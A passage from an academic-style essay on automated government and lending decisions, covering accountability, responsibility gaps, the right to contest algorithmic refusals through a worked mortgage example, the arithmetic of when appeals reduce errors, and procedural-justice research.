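Other critics of automation start from the reasons for letting agencies make decisions. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems were cutting people's benefits without giving them the notice, reasons and records they needed to challenge the cuts. She also found that programmers were making policy. Colorado's benefits system used more than 900 rules adopted without public consultation. Among other errors, it ended health coverage for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no law authorised.

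Calo and Citron (2021) extend this into an argument about legitimacy in *The Automated Administrative State*. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. On the usual account, Congress may hand some of that power to agencies because the world is complicated and agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly. But many agencies now rely on systems that they do not understand and that leave little room for discretion, so they are giving up the qualities that justified their power.

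Their main example is Arkansas, where in 2016 the state replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm, hoping to save money. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". The changes left some severely disabled people for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. A nurse who had visited the amputee could at least have explained her assessment to him. When a court required the officials responsible to answer questions about the algorithm, they admitted that they did not know how it worked and in many instances lacked the expertise to detect its errors.

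Defenders of automated government reply that officials have always relied on instruments they could not explain. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, not how it works. They argue that an agency could likewise justify an algorithm by showing that it meets its stated objective at least as well as the staff did. The comparison is fair where the agency can measure the outcome. An inspector can check a thermometer against another thermometer, but no agreed instrument measures how many hours of care a disabled person needs. If nurses' judgement was the only standard for setting those hours, an agency that stops using nurses can no longer check the algorithm.

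Calo and Citron do not think automation must have this effect. They want agencies to adopt technology where it adds to the agencies' expertise, and they blame much of the present trouble on a hostile political climate that leaves agencies short of money. Their argument therefore counts against agencies buying systems they cannot question, but it leaves open whether an agency with good technical staff could automate and remain answerable.

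### Responsibility gaps and misplaced blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody can be held responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that go on learning after their release. He assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The makers and operators of such a machine cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do. He argues that it would be unfair to blame them for what they could neither predict nor control, and that it makes no sense to blame the machine. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot close.

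This argument is weaker for loans and benefits than it first appears. A lender may be unable to predict that its model will wrongly refuse a particular applicant, but testing can show that the model wrongly refuses, say, one in twenty. If the lender uses the model anyway, it has knowingly accepted those errors and can be asked to defend that choice. The law also holds people liable for conduct they did not control. Employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes, and ministers answer to parliament for civil servants they have never met. The gap therefore affects blame more than compensation, but it still matters where the law makes compensation depend on fault, as Catherine Taylor found when she could not show that Tenant Tracker had been negligent.

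A real gap in answerability is more likely when a machine has no identifiable owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could treat the AI agent as a legal person for this limited purpose, and take its money or halt its software, without deciding whether it is conscious. The idea is less useful to someone wronged by an agency or bank, which is easy to find. It might do harm if it let a lender put its model into a separate legal entity with few assets and send complainants there.

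Automation can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators even though a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking that a valve had closed.

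Elish's cases show why putting a person in charge of an automated decision may not restore answerability, although they come mainly from aviation and nuclear power and cannot show how often benefits staff or recruiters take the blame for software. Wagner describes officials who approve a computer's results in a few seconds. They can be questioned about a decision but cannot say much in reply. The affected person then gets no useful answer, and the official may suffer for a choice that someone else made.

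### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide, and rejects them all. Such a right would be the obvious remedy if automation does take something valuable away. He limits the discussion to decisions by the state, and he would keep machines away from decisions that call for moral judgement.

Huq thinks the evidence suggests that machines are more accurate than people at tasks both can do. He cites Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), who estimated that the share of domestic violence defendants who reoffended after release could have fallen from 20% to 10% if courts had followed a machine's forecasts. Such estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened under different decisions, and they concern one kind of prediction. But anyone who defends human decisions as more accurate has to give up that defence wherever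 the machine turns out to be better.

People affected by a decision may want to take part in it for its own sake, or because they know something that would change the result. Huq finds little support in American law for a bare right to take part, and he doubts that a human hearing is always more dignified than an automated decision. An official may be hasty or prejudiced, and applicants may have to discuss their failings with a powerful stranger. Catherine Taylor's case gives his doubt some support, since she had to let an official examine her ankle for a tattoo.

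Huq argues that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so any new information people have would make no difference. This argument is persuasive when an applicant wants an exception to the rule, but not when the agency has its facts wrong. Under a rule that bars people with theft convictions, a good excuse makes no difference, but an applicant can still object that she is not the woman who was convicted. Huq also replies that appeals can introduce new errors as well as remove old ones.

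The state might owe people decisions that rest on reasons and treat them as individuals. Huq answers that officials often act without giving reasons, and that a machine's designers build reasons into it beforehand. Reuben Binns makes a stronger case for individual treatment in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. On his account, only human judgement can provide this, because an algorithm can only generalise from rules or data. Binns accepts that individual justice may conflict with consistency, because two officials who each consider a case on its merits may disagree.

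Huq replies that people generalise too, and that a machine can consider many facts about an individual. People don't generally think a seat-belt law wrongs careful drivers by ignoring their records. He makes a partial exception for decisions about what someone has already done. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at the laptop and someone who only knows the odds may both believe the screen is blue, but only the first person's belief depends on what the screen is showing. Similarly, a statistical finding that people like an applicant often commit fraud does not depend on whether she committed it. Punishing people on such evidence will not deter them, because behaving honestly would not have protected them.

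Huq thinks deterrence is the state's concern and not a ground for the individual to complain, but this seems to dismiss the individual's complaint too quickly. An honest person whom an agency labels a fraudster because of her neighbourhood has a serious grievance, which is that nothing she did could have prevented it. The case for individual treatment is therefore much stronger when a decision accuses someone than when it predicts something about them. Even then, individual treatment requires evidence about the person, which a human official may also fail to obtain.

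Human decisions might slow down an overactive state, keep officials alert or limit the power of those who own the machines. Huq shares some of the worries behind these arguments but doubts that an individual right to a human decision would help, because people who depend on a large organisation are poorly placed to restrain it one complaint at a time. Regular audits, or measures that break up concentrated power, would address the problem more directly.

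In place of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the state could not use a tool that was built on flawed data or fell below the industry's usual standards, and the tool would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. If a tool was bad, the remedy would be a better one. Huq accepts that this changes what a person in Catherine Taylor's position can claim. The important question for him is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about her. He points out that criminal courts, which convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, also accept that they will sometimes convict the innocent.

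The comparison with criminal courts also shows that Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine would not provide redress after a mistake. Courts accept some risk of wrongful conviction, but when they discover that a prisoner is innocent, they do not cite the trial system's low error rate as a reason to keep him in prison. Accepting errors in advance does not settle what an institution owes someone once it knows it decided their case wrongly. Huq makes a good case that people have no general right to a human decision, but he does not show that they have no claim to redress afterwards.

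### Answerability without a human decision

Several intermediate positions are meant to keep answerability while letting software decide. Under one, the institution that uses the system must answer for it. Lazar supports this with the premise that those who hold power over others must use it within limits and with proper authority, and that the public must be able to check that they do. Institutions therefore owe the public an explanation of their automated systems, including the data behind them, how easily a small change would alter a result, and who made which choices.

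One objection is that people would prefer an accurate decision to one they can understand, as they would with medical treatment. Lazar replies that patients can accept a treatment they don't understand because trials have tested it, they have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same result. Those conditions often do not hold when an institution uses software to exercise power. In Arkansas, for example, the agency had not adequately tested the system and wanted to save money, while the patients wanted care.

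Lazar's explanations, however, are primarily for the political community rather than the person affected. He allows that an institution may sometimes explain a system only to the public's representatives, to prevent people from exploiting the information. A parliamentary committee might then know exactly how a fraud-detection system works while someone wrongly accused of fraud knows nothing about it. The agency would be accountable in Bovens's sense without being answerable to the accused person. She would still need a way to raise her own case, such as the right to contest decisions, which Kaminski and Urban defend in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021).

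Some argue that institutions should justify a tool before they use it instead of relying on officials to supervise it afterwards. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the outcome. Critics of that approach argue that if the tool predicts better than judges do, judges who depart from it will tend to make matters worse, and if it predicts less well, they should not use it. On this view, an official's discretion cannot make up for a bad tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) also doubts that people can supervise algorithms as such policies expect.

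The dilemma leaves out cases where an official knows something that the tool does not, as Wanda Taylor did once she had seen the applicant's ankle. A tool can be better than officials on average and still make a mistake that any official could correct. Testing before use is a good way to keep an institution from adopting a poor system, but it cannot detect an incorrect record in one person's file.

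Software might also hear the grievance itself. An AI arbiter could take a complaint at any hour, ask questions and explain its conclusion, and people might accept this if a person took responsibility for its rulings. To be answerable, and not just a signatory, that person would need to understand the ruling, have the power to change it and accept the consequences if it was wrong. Otherwise they would be in Elish's crumple zone. This would not satisfy Tasioulas, because the person answering did not make the original decision, but it could provide a correction, reasons and compensation, which is most of what an affected person usually wants.

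Some administrative lawyers think automation could increase human contact, because software would process the files and leave staff time to listen to people and help them. A report by the Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center for Business and Government cited an estimate that US federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with customers and others outside their agencies, so there is room for more. But an agency that automates to save money is likely to cut the staff whose time it has freed, and Arkansas used its algorithm to replace the nurses' visits. It also matters whether the remaining staff can change a decision or can only express sympathy, as Goffman's consoler does.

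### Replacing an official and replacing a model

Replaceability seems to favour automation, because an agency can withdraw or retrain a model much faster than it can change a civil service. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 6,000 applications a year. If human caseworkers make the decisions, a tenth of them leave each year, and their replacements make half as many mistakes, wrong refusals fall to 5,700 in the first year. If a model makes the decisions and a retrained version makes half as many mistakes, wrong refusals fall to 3,000 a year as soon as the agency installs it.

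Retraining a model, like voting out a minister, does nothing for the 6,000 people the agency has already refused. It can also create new grievances. If the new model makes 3,000 mistakes and 2,000 of them are carried over from the old model, the other 1,000 affect people whom the old model would have treated correctly.

Software does make it easier to find people who never complained. Running the new model on last year's files would identify 4,000 of the 6,000, perhaps along with some people the agency was right to refuse. A new caseworker would need years to reread so many files. The search leads to redress only if the agency then contacts these people and pays what it owes them. The ease of replacing a model gives the agency no particular reason to do so.

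The threat of replacement also works differently for automated systems. In the election models, it can make officials work harder and lets voters keep the good ones. The threat cannot make an automated system work harder, but selection can work better than it does with politicians, because an agency can try several systems on the same past cases before choosing one. Any incentive to take care has to act on the people who build, buy and run the system, and they may be well protected. Withdrawing a faulty system can satisfy the public while everyone who approved it stays in post. In Easton's terms, blaming the software might preserve trust in the institution, but that trust would be poorly earned if the same managers went on to buy the next system.

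The power to replace a model usually belongs to the agency, the vendor or a court, and hardly ever to the people it affects. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that courts in many parts of the United States have used. The head of the company that makes it could influence bail decisions in all those places by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, no single person could have had such wide influence without going through legislatures or the courts. Voters can remove a governor or, in some states, a judge, but they have no vote on the company's management.

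Replacing an automated system can also take longer than the technology requires. Calo and Citron report that agencies have spent millions of dollars on automated systems and millions more on repairing them. A federal court stopped Arkansas from using its care algorithm, but officials in New York were still using the same one when Calo and Citron wrote. An agency that has let its experienced staff go may have no one to take over the decisions when a system fails.

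A government that can quickly correct a model can also quickly make it harsher. A minister who wants caseworkers to refuse more claims has to persuade or instruct hundreds of people, some of whom may object, resign or tell a journalist. Changing a threshold in a program may need the cooperation of only a few. Stern raises a similar concern about the courts. She thinks software might have advantages where politics has compromised the judges, but warns that governments and private companies could influence the software's design instead. Even if somebody can replace the model, an affected person therefore needs a way, independent of the people who control it, to have her own case reopened.

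## What a person needs to contest a decision, and when review reduces error

A person who wants her case reopened has to give some reason to think the decision was wrong, but when software made the decision, the institution holds most of the evidence. The institution can offer her *recourse* by telling her how to change her circumstances so that the same system decides differently next time. Or it can give her what she needs for *contestation*, which means challenging the past decision as wrong in order to have it revoked. Three papers from 2026 argue that researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on explanation and recourse, and that neither gives a wronged person much help.

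### A true explanation of a wrong refusal

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes an imaginary applicant, Aisha, whom a bank's software refuses a mortgage because her debts look too high for her income. To put numbers on her case, suppose the bank refuses anyone whose yearly debt payments exceed 40% of income. Aisha earns $40,000. Her file shows payments of $18,000, or 45%, but $6,000 of that is for a car loan she finished repaying last year. Her real payments are $12,000, or 30%, so under the bank's own rule she should get the mortgage.

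The bank sends her a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the result to change. The bank says it would have accepted her with $5,000 more income, which is true, since $18,000 is 40% of $45,000. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and the bank does not have to reveal how its model works. But Aisha already qualifies for the mortgage, and if she trusts this explanation, she may take a second job unnecessarily.

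A different, equally true counterfactual would have exposed the mistake. If the bank had told Aisha that she needed a debt ratio of 40% or less, she could have worked out that hers was 30%. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and software usually picks one that involves a small change, as its designers define small. Huang and Grote point out that data errors tend to be random, so the software won't reliably pick a counterfactual that would reveal one. In a case like Aisha's, they say the bank should simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

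Lenders may have commercial reasons to prefer recourse. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models a lender that can accept applicants, reject them, or set a requirement, such as extra income, and accept anyone who meets it. The model assumes that profitable applicants find the requirement no harder to meet, on average, than unprofitable ones, so meeting it can help the lender tell them apart. A lender has less reason to give Aisha proof that it made a mistake. It would gain a good customer, but the proof might expose it to a claim.

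### Evidence that could overturn the refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat contestation as the counterpart of recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct, whereas a person contesting it does not. They separate three things that "correct" might refer to:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the fact that the bank cares about, which is whether Aisha would repay.
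- The *epistemically correct* decision matches what her true circumstances warrant. If people in circumstances *x* repay with probability *r(x)*, and the bank has decided to lend whenever that probability exceeds a threshold *t*, it should lend to her if *r(x)* > *t*.
- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of *r*, applied to the circumstances in the bank's file.

The actual decision can therefore be wrong because the model's estimate or the file is wrong. In Aisha's case the file is wrong, which gives her a strong argument. If she proves that her payments are $12,000, and the bank's software accepts her at that figure, the bank can uphold the refusal only by overriding its own software. Freiesleben and colleagues hold institutions to their own standards because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court. But their framework doesn't help someone who thinks the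 40% limit itself is unfair.

Problems with the model are harder to prove. Training a model involves many choices that hardly affect its overall accuracy, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 30 of them would accept Aisha. If she deserves the mortgage, 70 are wrong about her, and if she does not, 30 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to tell people this figure.

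The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is the chance that a model picked from the 100 would accept her. The bank's model has already refused her, and 70 of the 100 would also refuse her, which hardly suggests that the refusal was wrong. She would have a much better complaint if 70 would have accepted her. Neither result would reveal the mistake in her file, because all 100 models would use the same false $6,000.

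Counterfactuals can also be evidence of a bad model, but they don't show which decision was wrong. If the software would have accepted somebody almost identical to Aisha, she may reasonably think that it should have treated them alike. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if she is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about her or someone similar to her. In their example, a model should accept applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 50%, but it accepts those between 25% and 75%. It correctly refuses an applicant with a 20% chance and wrongly accepts a similar applicant with a 26% chance.

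Aisha might also have evidence that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who shows her notes and early drafts. They prove that considering more evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the institution makes the best possible use of it. But the bank has no model that includes the contract, so a member of staff has to judge how much it matters, and Aisha has to persuade them.

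How much a person must prove depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the former. A counterfactual can meet that standard if it shows, for example, that an applicant's race changed the result. A single counterfactual rarely serves both recourse and contestation, partly because recourse concerns things a person can change, whereas discrimination usually concerns things she can't. A thorough check for discrimination also has to cover combinations of characteristics, since a model might accept a white man but refuse a Black woman, a Black man and a white woman with the same record. With five such characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations of changes to try.

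### Letting the applicant test the system

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting the affected person choose what to test. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they could request access to the version of the system that made it. They could then submit up to 50 sets of changed inputs and see the resulting scores. If a change that ought to be irrelevant turned a refusal into an acceptance, they would have grounds for appeal and the institution would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's hypothetical example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 when an employer's software requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71.

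Testing would help Aisha if she could enter all her own figures, because the system would accept her and she would know that her file must contain something different. If she could only vary the recorded figures one at a time without seeing them, she would have to guess that the debts were the problem. Huang and Grote, who also favour letting people run a limited number of tests, compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about her own life than the doctor does but doesn't know which parts of it matter. Huang and Grote would therefore give people case workers to help them decide what to test.

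Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among the cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they obtained some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. For claimants with such evidence, how well the institution had explained its decision made almost no difference to whether they succeeded. Stewart accepts that these results do not show that access to evidence causes claimants to win, because those with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and lawyers may decline weak cases.

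The coding raises further doubts. One person did all of it, and borderline claimants counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close to saying that they had a good case. The group without access also has only 11 finished cases, so the classification of a single case can affect the results. Stewart's discussion treats a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates as a case with access, but the case list records it as a case without access.

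### Gaming, secrecy and effort

Institutions object that people who can test a system will learn to game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as strategic behaviour that gets people results they do not merit. Aisha would be gaming the system if she moved a debt into her brother's name for a month, but not when she corrects the car loan or if she pays off a real debt before applying again.

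Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers can use concerns about gaming and trade secrets to hide biased or careless systems, so regulators should not accept such claims without scrutiny. They would first require institutions to disclose error rates for each group, since applicants cannot use those to game the system. If the rates differed between groups, the institution would have to explain why or disclose more. It could show some details to a regulator without revealing them to competitors.

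Limiting how many tests people can run makes the system harder to game, but it also makes the tests less useful to honest people. Huang and Grote accept a limit mainly because someone with unlimited tests might reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. They acknowledge that every test an institution withholds lowers a wronged person's chance of finding what she needs. Institutions might also cheat by making their software perform better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits to catch this.

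The effort required may be the hardest barrier to remove, because educated and confident people will get the most from any testing tool. Stewart proposes standard tests that run automatically on request and publicly funded services to help with the rest. These cost money, as case workers do, and Huang and Grote leave open how much it would be reasonable to spend.

| What the bank provides | What Aisha learns | Does it expose the false entry? | Main cost |
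|---|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual about income | $5,000 more would have been enough | No | She may chase income she does not need |
| Her own record | The bank is counting a loan she has repaid | Yes | Staff time to check her correction |
| Results from equally accurate models | How far the refusal depended on arbitrary choices | No | Training and checking extra models |
| Tests with changed inputs | Debt payments of $12,000 lead to acceptance | Yes, if she can enter her true figures | Safeguards against gaming, and her own effort |
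| A chance to submit new evidence | Whether a member of staff finds it persuasive | Only if she already suspects the debt figure | Staff time and negotiation |

Disclosing the record has by far the most benefit relative to its drawbacks in this case. The record reveals nothing about the model, so the objections about gaming and secrecy hardly apply.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

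Once Aisha appeals, somebody has to judge the appeal, and that person can also be wrong. Let *p* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *s* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. In *N* appeals, the reviewer removes *Nps* errors and adds *N*(1 − *p*)*f*. The number of errors falls only if

*ps* > (1 − *p*)*f*,

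which rearranges to

*p* > *f* / (*s* + *f*).

If a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong decisions and overturns 10% of right ones, review reduces errors only when more than about 11% (0.1/0.9) of the appealed decisions are wrong. When 30 of every 100 appealed decisions are wrong, this reviewer removes 24 errors and adds 7. When only 10 are wrong, the reviewer removes 8 and adds 9, leaving one more error than before.

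The threshold depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*, as a comparison of invented reviewers shows:

| Reviewer | *s* | *f* | Threshold for *p* | Errors removed and added per 100 appeals, *p* = 0.3 | The same, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders the whole case | 0.8 | 0.1 | 11% | 24 and 7 | 8 and 9 |
| Rarely overturns anything | 0.2 | 0.02 | 9% | 6 and 1.4 | 2 and 1.8 |
| Checks facts against documents | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 27 and 0.7 | 9 and 0.9 |
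| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 15 and 35 | 5 and 45 |

The reviewer who rarely overturns anything has a lower threshold than the one who reconsiders the whole case, but leaves 24 of 30 wrong decisions uncorrected. The threshold therefore shows whether review helps, but not how much. The reviewer who checks documents does well because the question is narrow. Deciding whether Aisha has repaid a car loan is much easier than reassessing whether she is a good risk, so an applicant who can identify the error also makes the reviewer more reliable.

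Appeal bodies often publish reversal rates, but these do not show whether review reduces errors. The reviewer who reconsiders the whole case overturns 31 decisions in 100 when *p* is 0.3 and 17 when it is 0.1. Someone who sees only the 17 reversals cannot tell that 9 of them were wrong.

### Who appeals

The share of wrong decisions among appeals can differ greatly from the share among all decisions. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If 30 of those 50 appeal, and so do 70 of the 950 it refused rightly, *p* is 30%. The reviewer who reconsiders the whole case would then reduce the number of errors from 50 to 33. If the same reviewer went through all 1,000 refusals, *p* would be only 5%. The reviewer would correct 40 wrong refusals but accept 95 people who should not have a mortgage, and the number of errors would rise to 105.

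This supports Huq's warning that putting a human behind every automated decision may increase errors. It also shows why an appeal can work where a blanket check fails. People who know their file is wrong bring those cases to the reviewer. Huq's own evidence for the danger is less convincing. After the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, and in some places almost doubled. But larger differences do not establish that judges made more errors, since a rule that gave everyone the same excessive sentence would produce no differences.

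Huq's more serious worry is about who appeals. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay on disputes such as those over computer-generated exam grades in 2020, gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who appeal low marks their children deserved. If such families file most of the appeals, *p* falls, and if they are good at persuading reviewers, *f* rises. Either change could make the appeals do more harm than good.

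Appeals can also spread errors less equally between groups while reducing their number. Suppose that 25 of the bank's 50 wrongly refused applicants are well off and 25 are poor. If 20 of the well-off applicants and 10 of the poor ones appeal, the reviewer corrects 16 of the well-off applicants' cases and 8 of the poor applicants' cases. That leaves 9 well-off people and 17 poor people wrongly refused, although the software treated the two groups equally.

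*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) presents a formal model in which appeals can also distort the original decision. In the model, an unbiased trial judge who strongly dislikes being overturned comes to favour litigants with more resources when losing litigants can appeal. Judges may also put in less effort. With automated decisions, the distortion could come from managers who are tired of complaints and might set the software to be more lenient with customers who tend to complain.

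Huq prefers audits of the whole system to individual appeals. The arithmetic partly supports him, because wrong decisions make up a smaller share of appeals as a model improves. If the bank wrongly refused only 10 people in 1,000, and people appealed at the same rates as before, *p* would be below 8%, and the same reviewer would add more errors than they removed. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, endorses Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right.

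However, this mainly counts against reviewers who decide the whole case again. A reviewer who only checked documents would still reduce errors at that point, and an audit of the model would be unlikely to find Aisha's car loan. Kaminski and Urban therefore argue for an individual right to contest as well as system-wide regulation. Some automated systems are also inaccurate. The Psyche essay reports that about 85% of the fraud labels produced by MiDAS, a Michigan benefits system, were false. If the same share of appealed decisions were wrong, the reviewer who reconsiders the whole case would remove 68 errors per 100 appeals and add fewer than two.

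### What the sum leaves out

The inequality covers only decisions that somebody appeals, so it leaves out the 20 people in the bank example who are wrongly refused and never complain. An institution can look for such cases itself. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the US food-assistance programme, with software that flags suspected errors for staff to check. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are real errors and that staff correct 80% of those. On these assumptions, *ps* is 0.64 and (1 − *p*)*f* cannot exceed 0.2, so checking the flags would reduce errors even if staff spoiled every correct case they checked.

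The 80% figures are assumptions, however, and the results depend on them. Checking only the flagged cases lets 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if the simulated software catches 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, and 21 if it catches all of them. Payment errors also include overpayments, so correcting these errors will reduce some families' benefits as well as restore others'.

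The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose missing out on a home Aisha could afford is five times as serious as the bank making a bad loan. For the reviewer who corrects 80% of wrong refusals and overturns 10% of right ones, the threshold falls from 11% to about 2%, so appeals at *p* = 0.1, which seemed slightly harmful, become clearly worthwhile. A bank may consider the bad loan more serious. A wrongful approval can also hurt the borrower, who may default and lose the home.

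Finally, an appeal may benefit people who lose it. In the more favourable example, 70 of the 100 appeals come from people whom the bank was right to refuse, and the calculation includes them only as chances for the reviewer to make a mistake. Under the group-value model, a respectful hearing could make these people more willing to accept the result. The Regulatory Review suggests that the hearing need not involve a human, since eBay customers who have used its automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. But people who trade often are more likely both to have a dispute and to return, so the comparison does not show that the tool satisfied anyone.

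## Surveys and field trials on fair treatment and social cohesion

If a respectful hearing makes people more willing to accept a decision against them, officials who listen and explain should help a society hold together. Researchers have tested this idea almost entirely on human officials, and far more often on police officers than on people who decide on benefits or loans. They have seldom measured social cohesion itself. Most researchers have asked people whether they trusted an authority or felt obliged to obey it, and a few have counted violent disputes, arrests or repeat offences.

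Researchers often report such results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. At *d* = 0.2, a random person from the better-treated group scores higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment made no difference. At *d* = 0.5, this rises to 64%.

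### Chicago, welfare offices and lost elections

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990) reports the best-known survey, carried out in Chicago. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked what they thought of the police and courts, what contact they had had with either, and how often they broke everyday laws such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought an officer or judge had treated them fairly were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate said they broke the law less.

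The second interview let Tyler check whether changes in attitude went with changes in behaviour, which a single survey cannot do. But only 291 of the people he interviewed again had recently dealt with the police or courts, so the part of the study about actual treatment has a much smaller sample than the full survey. Tyler also relied on people's own accounts of their lawbreaking, and someone who wants to appear respectable may both praise the courts and hide offences such as shoplifting.

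For *Unwanted Claims* (2000), the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed 50 people who received one of two American benefits, AFDC (cash aid for poor families with children) or SSDI (insurance payments for disabled workers). AFDC caseworkers could summon clients, question them about their private lives and cut their payments. Many clients concluded that complaining was useless or dangerous, and kept quiet. SSDI recipients dealt with their agency less often, usually when they had contacted it themselves, and were more likely to expect an answer. Both groups tended to assume that the rest of government worked like the agency they knew. In national survey data, Soss found that AFDC recipients were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, but SSDI recipients were not.

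SSDI recipients have a work history, while AFDC mothers were typically younger and poorer, and may have expected less from government before they met a caseworker. Soss partly addressed this difference by finding that AFDC clients who had also taken part in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it runs, were more hopeful about speaking up. However, confident parents may have been more likely to join Head Start. The interviews are more useful for showing how people can come to stay silent. The AFDC clients knew their human decision-maker by name, and many of them were afraid to complain to her.

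Elections provide a different test, because they regularly produce millions of losers. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson and four colleagues, used surveys from many democracies to compare people who had voted for winning and losing parties. The losers were less satisfied with democracy and trusted government less. In a 1997 study of eleven European countries, Anderson and Christine Guillory found that this gap was smaller where institutions share power with the minority than where the winner governs alone.

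This could mean that losers accept defeat more easily when somebody still has to listen to them. It could also mean that they have lost less, since a party that keeps some power can still win things for its voters. Countries that share power also differ from other countries in many other ways. The comparison therefore fits Popper's idea that people put up with a government they can later remove, but it does not test whether the prospect of removal makes them accept it.

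### Correlation and cause

The sharpest criticism of this research concerns studies of policing. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed studies of whether fair treatment by officers makes people obey the law. Many studies had found that people who perceive fair treatment also regard the police as legitimate, and that people who regard the police as legitimate report more compliance. Nagin and Telep argue that nobody had shown that a policy which improves treatment changes people's view of the police and thereby their behaviour.

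The cause might run the other way. Trinkner et al. (2019) explain in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* that people who already respect the police may judge an officer's conduct more kindly, and that law-abiding people may think well of both the officer's conduct and the institution. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) note in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* that researchers have still often treated the correlation as proof of cause. The dispute goes back at least to 1991, when Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski argued that belief in fair procedures leads Americans to accept unpopular Supreme Court rulings by making the Court seem more legitimate. James Gibson questioned the direction of the effect, and according to *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice*, neither side had evidence that could settle the dispute.

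Nagin and Telep's main point, which they say is more than a call for further randomised trials, is that people form their view of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, family and neighbours as well as from their own encounters. Suppose a woman's opinion is the average of 50 such influences, each scored from 0 to 10, and that average is now 4. One perfect encounter, scored 10, would raise it to about 4.1. On this view, a trial of a single polite conversation should find very little effect, but decades of good conduct by officials could still make a society much more cohesive. The argument therefore weakens the case for short training courses more than it weakens the original claim about answerable officials.

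They also doubt that respect for the police has much to do with serious crime, since most people think robbery is wrong whatever they think of the police. Whether people pay taxes honestly or report a change in income to a benefits office may depend more on what they think of the institution, but this is a guess that the police studies cannot confirm.

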